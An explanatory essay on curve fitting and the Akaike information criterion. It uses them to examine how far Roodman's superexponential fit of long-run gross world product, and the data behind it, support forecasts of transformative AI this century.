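# The Curve-Fitting Problem and Long-Run Economic Growth: When a Fitted Trend Justifies Belief in a Coming Change

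## What a fitted curve claims, and the growth argument for transformative AI

Curve fitting means finding a mathematical curve that runs close to a set of measurements. Infinitely many curves run close to any finite set of measurements, and they differ where nobody has measured. The curve-fitting problem is how to decide which curve to believe. Philosophers traditionally held that the data are no guide to the curve's form, so it has to be chosen on grounds of simplicity, background theory or prior probabilities. Forster and Sober (1994) argued against that view in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*. They used a result of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to estimate from the data how accurately each form of curve will predict, which gives a reason to prefer one form over another.

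The choice of curve matters a great deal when forecasting long-run economic growth. Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% growth in 2026, as reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Ten thousand years ago, a doubling took roughly 3,000 years, though figures that old are very uncertain.

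Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compares two quite different futures that could follow this record. American output per person has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, the catch-up growth of poorer countries should fade, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow. A reasonable forecast is therefore that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century. Roodman also fitted a curve to GWP since 10,000 BCE and extended it. Output on the extended curve becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

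Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, illustrates the contrast with two charts of the same data. The chart that starts in 1950 shows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the obvious forecast is continued growth at the same rate. The other starts in 5000 BC and turns nearly vertical close to the present. Karnofsky regards the long chart as the whole story and the short one as a small part of it. But a longer record is a better guide only if the same process drives growth in both the early centuries and the coming ones, and neither chart can establish that.

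### The vocabulary of curve fitting

Suppose someone measures a child's height on every birthday from the second to the twelfth, and it rises from 87 cm by roughly 6 cm a year. The straight lines height = a + b × age form a *family of curves*, which statisticians also call a model. The numbers a and b are its *adjustable parameters*. Fitting picks one line from the family by setting a and b, here at about 75 and 6. *Fit* is how close a curve comes to the measurements, so a line that misses each height by half a centimetre fits better than one that misses by five. A formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit the measurements perfectly. Here, one with eleven could pass exactly through all eleven points.

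Using the line to predict height at age seven and a half is *interpolation*, prediction inside the range of conditions that the data cover. Using it to predict height at age thirty is *extrapolation*, prediction outside that range, and it gives 255 cm. That prediction is wrong because of a *regime change*, a change in the process that generates the measurements. In this case, the growth plates in the bones close at the end of puberty. We can't infer this from the eleven heights and know to expect it only from how other children have grown.

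Someone who fits a line to a child's heights is claiming that the line summarizes those heights fairly. Using the line to predict the child's height at thirty also assumes that the child will keep growing as it did before. The quality of the fit is direct evidence for how good the summary is, but it is hard to say how much it supports the prediction.

### Two laws of growth

Let y stand for GWP and t for time in years. Exponential growth obeys the equation

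dy/dt = s·y

The left side is the amount added per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which is s no matter how large the economy is. Collecting the terms in y on one side gives dy/y = s·dt, and integrating gives ln y = ln y₀ + st, or y = y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is output at the start. Every doubling takes the same time, (ln 2)/s years, which is about 23 years at 3% growth and 35 years at 2%.

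In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied a more general law to world population. In Roodman's notation it is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate is now s·y^B, where the exponent B, the *scale effect*, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B is zero, the law reduces to exponential growth. If B is positive, growth is *superexponential*, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as output does. Many writers call this form hyperbolic.

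The solution takes the same steps. Separating the variables gives y^(−(1+B))·dy = s·dt, and integrating from the starting point gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

With B positive, the right side falls at a constant pace and reaches zero at the time tc = y₀^(−B)/(sB). When y^(−B) reaches zero, y is infinite. Written in terms of that date, the solution is

y = (sB(tc − t))^(−1/B)

and tc is the *explosion year*.

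It may seem odd that a quantity could pass every finite level by a fixed date. The case B = 1 shows how. The growth rate is then proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and needs half the time for its next doubling. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500, the third 250, and so on. The total time for all the doublings, without end, is

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 years

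Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, use up 1,998 of those years. All the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, fall within the last two.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates have risen roughly linearly with the size of the world economy, which corresponds to B = 1. Roodman's own estimate is lower, about 0.55. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a forum post that disputes the accelerating-growth account, Roodman pointed out that any B above zero produces an explosion year. At 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes a little over three times as long as the first doubling.

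Acceleration alone, however, does not produce a finite date. Ord (2026) gives the general test in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If dy/dt = f(y), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(y) from the starting level upward, so there is a finite date only if that integral is finite. When f(y) = y·log y, growth is still faster than any exponential, but successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum has no limit. Output rises as a double exponential and never becomes infinite. So someone who fits the power-law family and finds B above zero has found acceleration in the data, but the finite date also depends on the choice of family.

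Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects output to become infinite. Ord thinks a law can describe part of a trajectory very well and then stop holding, as exponential growth often describes the early part of an S-shaped curve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on AI progress, calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In the solution above, the growth rate s·y^B equals 1/(B(tc − t)). With B at 0.55, growth is 3% a year about sixty years before the explosion year and reaches 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth", only six or seven years before it. A forecast of explosive growth based on this law therefore requires the law to hold until quite near the point where almost everyone agrees it must fail.

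### From growth to transformative AI

The term *transformative AI* comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It means AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under Karnofsky's more detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some epoch-making technology, or if it could do, at similar cost, the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or most of its wages. Surveillance or weapons technology that drove a change of the same size would also qualify.

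Readers tended to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" meant. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, explained that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller, and charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

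Karnofsky's criteria for transformative AI do not include a growth rate. Others have defined the term using one. Davidson reports that Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used it for AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year. The choice of definition affects what a growth curve could show. Under Karnofsky's definition, an AI-built surveillance state might qualify without a growth explosion, and a growth explosion might have a cause other than AI.

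The argument that links the two runs through Karnofsky's "most important century" series, published on the blog Cold Takes. Its steps are these:

1. Over thousands of years, the growth of the world economy has accelerated.
2. The steady growth of the last two centuries is a brief and unusual stretch of that history, and it cannot continue indefinitely.
3. Growth may accelerate again, and if the long-run pattern resumes it will do so this century.
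4. The likeliest cause of a new acceleration is AI.
5. So transformative AI this century would not be a break with economic history, and forecasts of it do not face an extraordinary burden of proof on that account.

Karnofsky supports the second step with arithmetic. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years, and the galaxy probably holds fewer than 10^70 atoms. The calculation is sound, but the limit it identifies is thousands of years away, so ordinary growth could continue for many more centuries. It also gives no reason to expect an explosion rather than stagnation or collapse, which Karnofsky also names as ways steady growth could end.

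The argument depends mostly on its third step, which combines the modest claim that growth *may* accelerate again with the bolder claim that it may do so this century. The modest claim does not need a fitted curve. Davidson defends it by appealing to humility. Growth has become perhaps a hundred times faster over human history, which economists of a thousand years ago would hardly have foreseen, and people who do not understand why it happened should not rule out a further increase. Davidson also considers the opposing evidence that growth in the richest countries has not sped up since 1900 and has lately slowed. But growth also seems to have slowed for about a thousand years after 1 CE before picking up again. These points leave another acceleration possible but do not indicate when it would happen, so the claim about this century depends on Roodman's curve.

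The curve does not support the fourth step, because its only variable is GWP and it contains no information about AI. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, calls AI "the most plausible channel" for another explosion. Karnofsky, in *The Duplicator*, argues that growth accelerated when more output led to more people and therefore more ideas, and that AI able to do research could restore that loop. These are arguments about causes, and they would be about as strong or weak if nobody had fitted a curve.

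In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky answers the objection that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, that transformative AI would mean something like 100% a year or more, and that the world does not change that fast. He uses the long record to show that it sometimes has. Karnofsky says the projection is a perspective on the burden of proof and not the main forecast, and passes on Roodman's advice to read it loosely, as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century."

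In 2021, Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. These estimates rest largely on other grounds. Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* cites comparisons between the computing power used to train AI and that of the human brain, and surveys of AI researchers. A further report, based only on how long and how hard people had tried to build such systems, gave a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Most of this work, including Roodman's and Davidson's, came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky was helping to run, so the reports agree but are not fully independent of one another.

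Karnofsky also considers what happens if the first step is wrong. The main rival account divides history into separate "growth modes" (before farming, after farming, after industry), each with its own rate and no continuous acceleration within it. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky accepts that this would undermine Roodman's projection, but expects a replacement to have similar implications. Robin Hanson, an economist who modelled history as a series of such modes, also found that a much faster one could begin within a century. The argument from growth theory would still hold, though with less historical support. Karnofsky thinks the conclusions would still look about right and the arguments would be "some amount weaker". That is fair, since the argument has several supports, but it also means that someone could accept nearly everything in the series and still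 think the fitted curve worthless as evidence.

We can ask whether the growth argument is worthless separately from whether transformative AI is coming. A superexponential curve closely fits the record of gross world product (GWP) over twelve thousand years, and extending the curve gives growth far above anything in living memory within a few decades. What must be true of the record, the choice of curve, and the process that generated the numbers for that fit to support that forecast?

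## How the long-run growth record was put together

No measurements of world output exist for 5000 BCE, so Roodman's series uses an estimate of $2.02 billion, which is a world population of 5 million multiplied by an average income of $404 a year. These are international dollars at 1990 prices, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. The population figure comes from the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 reference book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman used a formula to calculate the income from that same population figure.

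### The population figures

McEvedy and Jones reported populations for every part of the world, in many places for two thousand years or more, although censuses began only in the late eighteenth century. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examined how they estimated populations without censuses. McEvedy and Jones admitted that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages. For Burma they cited a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, yet their figures start in 400 BCE. Where they had no data, they borrowed growth rates from neighbouring countries or judged how many people the local economy could support. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900.

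Estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE are even cruder. Most writers use Edward Deevey's, which he made in 1960 by multiplying a guessed population density by a guessed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, he multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres to get about 1 million people. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced Deevey's numbers with newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people that Kenneth Weiss had published in 1984. Roodman found that Weiss's own density and area multiply to 9.65 million. Roodman kept Deevey's figures, but his preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE and does not use them.

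Published series for world population rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because their compilers mostly copied, adjusted or extended one another's figures. McEvedy and Jones wanted their totals to be consistent with earlier ones. The economist Angus Maddison, whose income estimates dominate this field, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. In a 1993 study of population and technology, Michael Kremer also relied heavily on them for the period from 10,000 BCE to 1900. The economic historian Brad De Long used Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used De Long's output series. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes HYDE, a database of past population and land use. Its figures before 1950 come largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and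 one other compilation.

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, noted that the agreement among the estimates does not make them correct. De Long also noted one outlier, an estimate by Kenneth Blaxter that puts the population around 5000 BCE at about eight times the usual figure.

### De Long's backward projection

Far fewer people have tried to estimate income. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious candidates for a long-run series of world output, De Long's and Maddison's.

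When De Long wrote, Maddison's world estimates went back to 1820. To estimate earlier incomes, De Long relied on Malthus's theory that population grows when people earn more than they need to subsist, and that this growth pushes income back down. On this theory, the rate of population growth indicates how far income stood above subsistence. De Long found that from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per head. The fit was close, with an adjusted R² of 0.84.

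De Long then assumed that the same relation held before 1820 and used it to estimate incomes from the population record. When population barely grew, as in 1 million BCE, the relation gives an income of about $340 a year. Around 1500, smoothed population growth was about 0.15% a year, which adds roughly $172 and brings the income to $512.

Maddison later published world estimates for earlier dates, and Roodman compared them with De Long's:

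| Income per head | De Long | Maddison (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $404 | $467 |
| 1000 CE | $494 | $453 |
| 1500 CE | $512 | $566 |

The income levels in the two columns are within 14% of each other, which is good for figures this old, but the changes over time differ. De Long has income rising 22% in the first thousand years and only 4% in the next five hundred, while Maddison has it falling 3% and then rising 25%. A law of growth is a claim about changes, so someone fitting one would reach different conclusions depending on which column they used.

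De Long reports that Maddison assumed income stayed constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820 and grew by 0.1% or 0.2% a year elsewhere. A mismatch between their figures therefore doesn't show that De Long's are wrong. But Roodman has good reason to distrust De Long's method, which extends a relation observed in the nineteenth century into the distant past. Economies were escaping the Malthusian limit in the nineteenth century, so the relation may not describe the millennia when the limit held.

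De Long also adjusted for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth since then by four. This lowers estimated output in 5000 BCE from $1.91 billion to $0.51 billion. The incomes above do not include the adjustment. Roodman dropped it because goods also improved before 1800 and nobody knows by how much.

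### Roodman's interpolation

Roodman set income at $400, Maddison's estimate of subsistence, for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and used Maddison's figures for 1 CE, 1000 CE and 1500 onward. Revisions for Western Europe raised the 1500 figure to $625. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population.

The $404 for 5000 BCE comes out as follows. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population rose from 4 million to 168 million and income from $400 to $467. By 5000 BCE population had reached 5 million, which on a logarithmic scale is ln(5/4)/ln(168/4), or about 6% of the way. Income therefore gets 6% of its own rise:

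400 × (467/400)^0.06 ≈ $404

Half of the 36 output values in Roodman's preferred series use an income figure from this formula. The formula makes little difference to the oldest values, because population grew 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE while income per person grew only 17%. The ancient part of the GWP record therefore almost entirely reflects population.

It matters more in the Middle Ages. World population fell from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, the century of the Black Death, so the formula lowers income from $551 to $541. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague, as Roodman acknowledges. In a series Roodman also compiled for France, income rises 26% over the same century. From 1280, that series is based on wages and prices in sources such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. It covers only one country, but the world figure lacks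 this kind of evidence.

The formula also does not express a consistent theory. Between 1 CE and 1000 CE, the same rule makes income fall as population rises, because Maddison's income figure for 1000 CE is slightly below the one for 1 CE.

### Circularity and random error

Suppose the parent measuring a child's height each birthday misreads the tape by a centimetre or so, sometimes high and sometimes low. The points scatter around the child's true heights, and with enough of them the errors roughly cancel. Now suppose the parent forgot to measure on the fifth to eighth birthdays and filled in those heights by drawing a straight line from the fourth to the ninth. Those four points will lie on a straight line however the child grew, so they make a straight-line fit look better without providing any evidence about whether growth was straight.

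De Long filled in incomes before 1820 using a rule that ties income to population growth. Anyone who used those incomes to test whether income and population growth moved together in the Malthusian era would simply recover the rule's $1,165. The rule also affects growth curves. Kremer calculated that, until 1950, the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size. Under De Long's rule, income must then rise with population too, so acceleration in the population figures produces acceleration in income per head. That rise in income is not separate evidence that people were becoming more productive.

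The population figures also involve circular reasoning. McEvedy and Jones defended their total for 1 CE partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Guinnane cites the demographers John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr, who called this dangerously circular. Assuming exponential growth favours a steady growth rate, so it did not create the acceleration in Roodman's curve. But it could have smoothed out stops and surges in the data, which would make any smooth law fit better than it should.

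HYDE offers population estimates at even intervals, but Roodman did not use them because interpolated values add "spurious information content" when the interpolated quantity is the thing being modelled. The same objection applies to Roodman's own interpolated incomes, though less strongly because income changed so little before 1 CE.

Even ordinary errors in these figures are partly systematic. McEvedy and Jones rounded small populations to the nearest 100,000 and large ones to the nearest 5 or 25 million, so the size of the error depends on the size of the population. Rounding can also badly distort growth estimates. They have Portugal growing by 39% between 1400 and 1500, but Guinnane calculates that their rounding rules allow anything from 19% to 58%. Some of this error cancels in a world total, but errors that many countries share because the same guess went into all their figures don't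 cancel.

### How far the errors move the forecast

HYDE gives rough margins of error for population, which Roodman reports as 1% in 2000, 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 100% in 10,000 BCE. There is no stated probability that the true population falls within these margins. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues estimate that 4.4 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million.

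Roodman used these margins to weight the fit, giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. Roodman also refitted the curve twice, once with every value reduced according to its margin and once with every value increased. Output in 10,000 BCE falls to 37% of its original value in the first run and rises to 272% in the second, while recent output changes by about 1%. Roodman then repeated the fit with De Long's series. Because that series ends in 2000, Roodman cut the original series off at the same year to make the comparison fair.

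| Data | Scale effect (B) | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's series to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Old values scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Old values scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Roodman's series to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B stays far above zero in every test. Changing the old values together moves the explosion year by three or four years, and replacing them with De Long's moves it by nine. Leaving out the well-measured years after 2000 moves it by sixteen, so in these tests the date depends more on data from the last two decades than on the estimates for antiquity.

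The scaling tests cannot detect errors that change the shape of the ancient record, because they shift neighbouring values smoothly up or down together. Recorded output grew by 42% between 5000 and 4000 BCE. Scaling the series down changes that growth to 46%, and scaling it up changes it to 39%. But by HYDE's margins of error, each of the two values could be wrong by more than 80%. If only the earlier value were 50% too high, true growth over that millennium would have been 113%.

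Substituting De Long's series has a different weakness, because it changes the income estimates but not the population estimates. De Long's population figures, like Roodman's, come from McEvedy and Jones through Kremer. Before 1 CE, output in both series depends almost entirely on population, so they share nearly all their possible errors. Blaxter's figure for 5000 BCE would have provided a more severe test, because it implies about 40 million people, nearly three times the number in Roodman's series for 3000 BCE.

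These errors don't put the broad fact of acceleration in doubt. For any starting population in HYDE's range, average population growth from 10,000 BCE to 1700 was between about 0.04% and 0.1% a year, compared with roughly 1% now. But the errors leave the path between those rates uncertain, including whether growth sped up gradually or in a few jumps. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* disputes the view that it sped up smoothly.

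### What newer estimates change

Maddison died in 2010, and other scholars have continued his work as the Maddison Project. Its 2023 database covers 169 countries up to 2022. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) keeps the 1990 price comparison between countries as the base, and adds a 2011 comparison for the years after 1990 and a new comparison of the United States and Britain for 1909. These changes improve the modern part of the record.

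The earliest part of the record has hardly changed. The project's regional estimates start in 1820. For earlier world output, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) applies growth rates from Maddison's 2010 file, which the site still listed among its sources in July 2026. That series starts in 1 CE, so it can't be used to check the first ten thousand years of Roodman's series. Better population research exists for some regions, but it often produces a wide range of estimates. Guinnane notes that estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico City before European contact once ran from 1.2 to 18 million, and that later work narrowed the range to between 1.2 and 6.1 million.

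The most useful addition is a set of income series for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) concludes from these series that there were pockets of growth before 1820, but that the world economy began to accelerate only afterwards. This may count against any account of gradual acceleration in income per head, but the picture for total output is less clear. In Roodman's series, total output grew by 0.13% a year in the seventeenth century and by 0.52% a year between 1700 and 1820, with nearly all of the growth in the second period coming from population.

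## How the Akaike criterion chooses between curves

Every record contains some error, and the record of economic growth contains a great deal, so a perfect fit is a bad sign. Suppose the child whose parent measured eleven birthdays really grows along a straight line in those years, and the parent's misreadings have a standard deviation of 1 cm. A polynomial with eleven parameters passes through every point, but only by following each misreading. Its typical error is nearly 10 cm at age two and a half and more than 8 metres at thirteen. The best straight line misses most of the points slightly, but its typical error is about half a centimetre at two and a half and two-thirds of a centimetre at thirteen.

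A curve *overfits* when it follows random errors in the data as well as the trend, which makes its predictions of new data less accurate. Akaike found a way to estimate this loss of accuracy using only the original data.

### Choosing a family, then a curve

*How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* treats curve fitting as two decisions. A researcher first chooses a family of curves, such as straight lines, and then picks the curve in that family that fits the data best.

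The best member of a family of curves is the one with the highest *likelihood*, which is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under that curve. If the errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the log-likelihood equals a constant minus half the *sum of squares*, the total of the squared distances between the data and the curve. The best member is then the curve with the smallest sum of squares.

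Choosing the family is harder, because fit always favours the more flexible one. Every straight line a + bx is also a parabola a + bx + cx² with c = 0, so the best parabola fits at least as well as the best line. The best cubic fits at least as well as the best parabola, and so on up to the curve that passes through every point. Scientists usually choose a much simpler curve than that.

For a long time nobody could say what justified preferring simpler curves. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy recall in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* that most attempts to explain simplicity linked it to beauty and elegance, which made it look like a matter of taste. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, divides the problem into three tasks: measuring simplicity, justifying its use, and deciding how much fit to give up for it. Thomas Kuhn thought scientists' answers to the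 third were just personal preference.

Simplicity is awkward to measure. The straight-line family has fewer adjustable parameters than the parabolas, so it seems simpler. But as Sober points out, it also makes an extra assumption, that c, the coefficient of the squared term, is zero, and people often say that simpler theories make fewer assumptions.

Forster and Sober avoid much of this problem by changing the goal to finding the family of curves that will predict best. A preference for fewer parameters follows from their answer.

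### Predictive accuracy and Akaike's theorem

The *predictive accuracy* of a family is its average success in the following procedure:

1. Collect a set of data from the process under study.
2. Find the family's best-fitting curve for those data.
3. Collect a second set of data from the same process.
4. Calculate the log-likelihood of the curve from step 2 on the data from step 3.

A family's predictive accuracy is the average result over many repetitions, each with fresh data for both fitting and testing. Forster and Sober also divide by N, the number of data points, so that the figure does not depend on the size of the data set.

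Choosing the family with the highest predictive accuracy is the same as choosing the one whose fitted curves lie closest to the true curve on average, as Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022) explain in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Nobody can carry out the procedure endlessly, and in economic history nobody can carry it out even once. Akaike proved that a single data set is enough to estimate the result:

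estimated predictive accuracy = (1/N) × (log-likelihood of the best member − k)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the family. The estimate is approximately unbiased, meaning its errors average out to nearly zero over many data sets. Statisticians usually multiply the bracket by −2, so that lower scores are better, and call the result the *Akaike information criterion*, or AIC.

A family with one parameter shows where the k comes from. Suppose a table is exactly 100 cm long, and someone measures it four times with errors of variance 1, getting 101, 99, 102 and 100. The best estimate of the length is the average, 100.5. The squared distances of the readings from this estimate add up to 5, while those from the true length add up to 6. The estimate fits these readings better than the true length does, by 1, because it was calculated from them.

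If the same person takes four new readings, their squared distances from the true value, 100, will add up to 4 on average, and their squared distances from the estimate, 100.5, will add up to 5. The estimate therefore does worse than the truth on new data by 1, the same amount by which it did better on the old data. This example is typical, because over many repetitions the gain on old data and the loss on new data both average exactly 1. Since the log-likelihood is minus half the sum of squares, the gain and the loss each average half a unit of log-likelihood.

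The most accurate curve in a family fits old and new data equally well on average, because neither set determined it. Compared with that curve, the fitted curve has a log-likelihood that is on average k/2 higher on the old data and k/2 lower on new data, where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The fitted curve's log-likelihood on the old data therefore overstates its log-likelihood on new data by an average of k, so Akaike's formula subtracts k.

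The child's heights give the same result. If growth is really a straight line, the best-fitting line has an average sum of squares of 9 on the eleven old measurements and 13 on eleven new ones at the same ages. The polynomial with eleven parameters has 0 on the old measurements and 22 on the new ones. Adding 2k to the old figures gives 9 + 4 = 13 for the line and 0 + 22 = 22 for the polynomial, which are the averages on the new measurements.

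A family of curves can also be too rigid. If the child's growth follows a curve, no straight line can match it, but the resulting error is the same on average for old and new data. The fit to the old data already includes this error, so the criterion doesn't need to correct for it.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 22 measurements with error variance 1, so that the score is the sum of squares plus 2k.

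| Family | k | Sum of squares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2 | 20 | 24 |
| Parabolas | 3 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Parabolas, if they fitted better | 3 | 17 | 23 |

AIC selects the parabola over the line only if the third parameter reduces the sum of squares by more than 2. With a sum of squares of 18.5, the parabola fits better than the line but has a worse AIC score, so AIC selects the line. If the sum were 17, AIC would select the parabola.

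The half-point difference between 24 and 24.5 is weak evidence. A useless parameter lowers the sum of squares by 1 on average, by fitting noise, and by more than 2 about 16% of the time. So when the truth is a straight line, AIC will select the parabola about one time in six, however much data there is. With plenty of data, this mistake does little harm within the range of the measurements, because the estimate of c will be close to zero. It can do much more harm far outside that range, where x² is large.

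Akaike's result gives a reason to prefer families with fewer parameters. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, argues that this is not the same as preferring simplicity. People judge sin x simpler than sin x + cos x without counting parameters, and biologists have compared growth curves for salmon that have the same number of parameters but do not look equally simple. Bonk thinks that scientists call a type of curve simple when it has often worked before. On that view, success in other fields gives some support to both exponential growth and power laws, the type of curve to which the superexponential solution belongs. The objection does not undermine Forster and Sober's advice about prediction, since Akaike's theorem concerns the number of parameters, whether or not that number measures simplicity.

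### What the theorem assumes

Akaike's theorem needs three assumptions. The most important is that the old and new data come from the same true curve, with the same kind of error. The theorem is about predicting more data like the data already collected, so it doesn't apply after a regime change.

It also assumes *asymptotic normality*. If someone repeated the study many times, the estimates of each parameter would have to be approximately normally distributed, and more closely so with larger data sets. Most well-behaved families satisfy this, but Dowe and colleagues describe a case in which AIC fails badly. Points fall at random between 0 and 1, and AIC is used to judge whether the process leaves some stretch of that interval empty. With 100 points, the largest gap that arises by chance is about 0.046 wide. A family that allows for a gap needs two parameters, one for each end, and fitting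 them to this chance gap improves the AIC score by more than 5 points. AIC therefore selects a gap that is not there. The likelihood drops abruptly to zero when the supposed gap covers a data point, so estimates of its ends are not normally distributed.

Finally, the sample must be large compared with the number of parameters. In ordinary regression, statisticians correct the score for small samples by adding 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1). For 36 data points and three parameters, the correction is 0.75, which is larger than the half-point difference in the worked example.

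Sample size also affects the choice because the log-likelihood adds up over the data points, while the AIC penalty stays the same however many there are. Suppose someone enters each of the 22 measurements twice by mistake. The duplicates add no information, but they double the sums of squares, so the line now scores 40 + 4 = 44 and the parabola 37 + 6 = 43. AIC now selects the parabola.

The growth record has a milder version of this problem because many of its older figures were derived from one another. If the 36 values in Roodman's series contain less information than 36 independent values would, a calculation that treats their errors as independent will exaggerate the differences between families of curves.

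### Curves made to fit

Forster and Sober noticed that a careless use of AIC would defeat its purpose, and they called this the *sub-family problem*. In the worked example, the best parabola has a sum of squares of 18.5. Someone could treat that one curve, with its values of a, b and c fixed, as a family of its own. The new family has no adjustable parameters, so its score is 18.5, far better than the straight line's 24. Doing the same with a 22-parameter polynomial that passes through every point would give a perfect score of 0. The curve that AIC was supposed to rule out would then have the best score.

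In the Akaike criterion, k is the number of parameters left free in the family. It is therefore zero for the one-curve family, even though whoever made that family adjusted three parameters. The score must be misleading for some reason other than a miscount of k.

Forster and Sober distinguish two kinds of bias. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 7 kg for an object, and someone tosses a coin and adds 10 kg for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. Over many weighings the additions and subtractions cancel, so the method is statistically unbiased. But anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that 17 kg is too high. Forster and Sober call such an estimate *epistemically biased*.

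They then analysed the error in Akaike's estimate with what they called a meta-theorem, the Error Theorem, which divides the error into three parts. One part, the *sub-family error*, causes the trouble. Each possible curve can be treated as a point in a space, where points closer to the truth predict better. Noise in the data pushes the best-fitting curve away from the truth in some direction. If a small family's most accurate member lies in the same direction, the noise makes that family look better than it is. A family made from the best-fitting curve always lies in that direction, so we know its score is too good.

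Fatollahi and Alishahi accept most of this argument but think it applies too widely. It relies only on the family being small and its best curve being close to the data, so it would also seem to discredit a curve that some theory had specified exactly before anyone collected the data. But if such a curve fit as well as the best cubic, that should be impressive evidence for the theory.

Their own solution is to ask what score the analyst would have calculated if the data had come out differently. The analyst who builds a family from the best-fitting curve would have built a different family. That method overestimates accuracy on average, by four units of log-likelihood for a curve taken from the cubics, which have four parameters. The analyst with a theory would have tested the same curve whatever the data, and Akaike's theorem applies to that test as usual.

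They checked this with ten million simulated data sets of 100 points each. Scores for curves built from the best-fitting cubic overestimated accuracy by an average of 3.9991 units, almost exactly the expected 4. They also scored one fixed curve, close to the true one, on every data set. When the best cubic landed near that fixed curve, the fixed curve's score overestimated its accuracy by only 0.43 units on average, while its lead over the cubic family averaged 3.22, so most of the lead was genuine. The size of the remaining error is specific to a fixed curve this close to the truth, but the simulation shows that how a curve became a candidate affects how far its score can be trusted.

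Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that considering any candidate family requires a positive reason independent of the current data. The same rule applies to fixing a parameter. Fixing the scale effect B at 1 because a theory of growth required it would be legitimate, but fixing it at 0.55 because Roodman's fit gave that value, and then claiming to have one parameter fewer, would repeat the sub-family trick.

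The rule also limits how many families an analyst may try. Suppose the true curve is a straight line and someone tests ten useless extra terms, one at a time. If the terms are independent, there is about an 82% chance that at least one will score better than the line on AIC. Choosing the lowest score among many candidates introduces bias, even if each candidate's score is unbiased.

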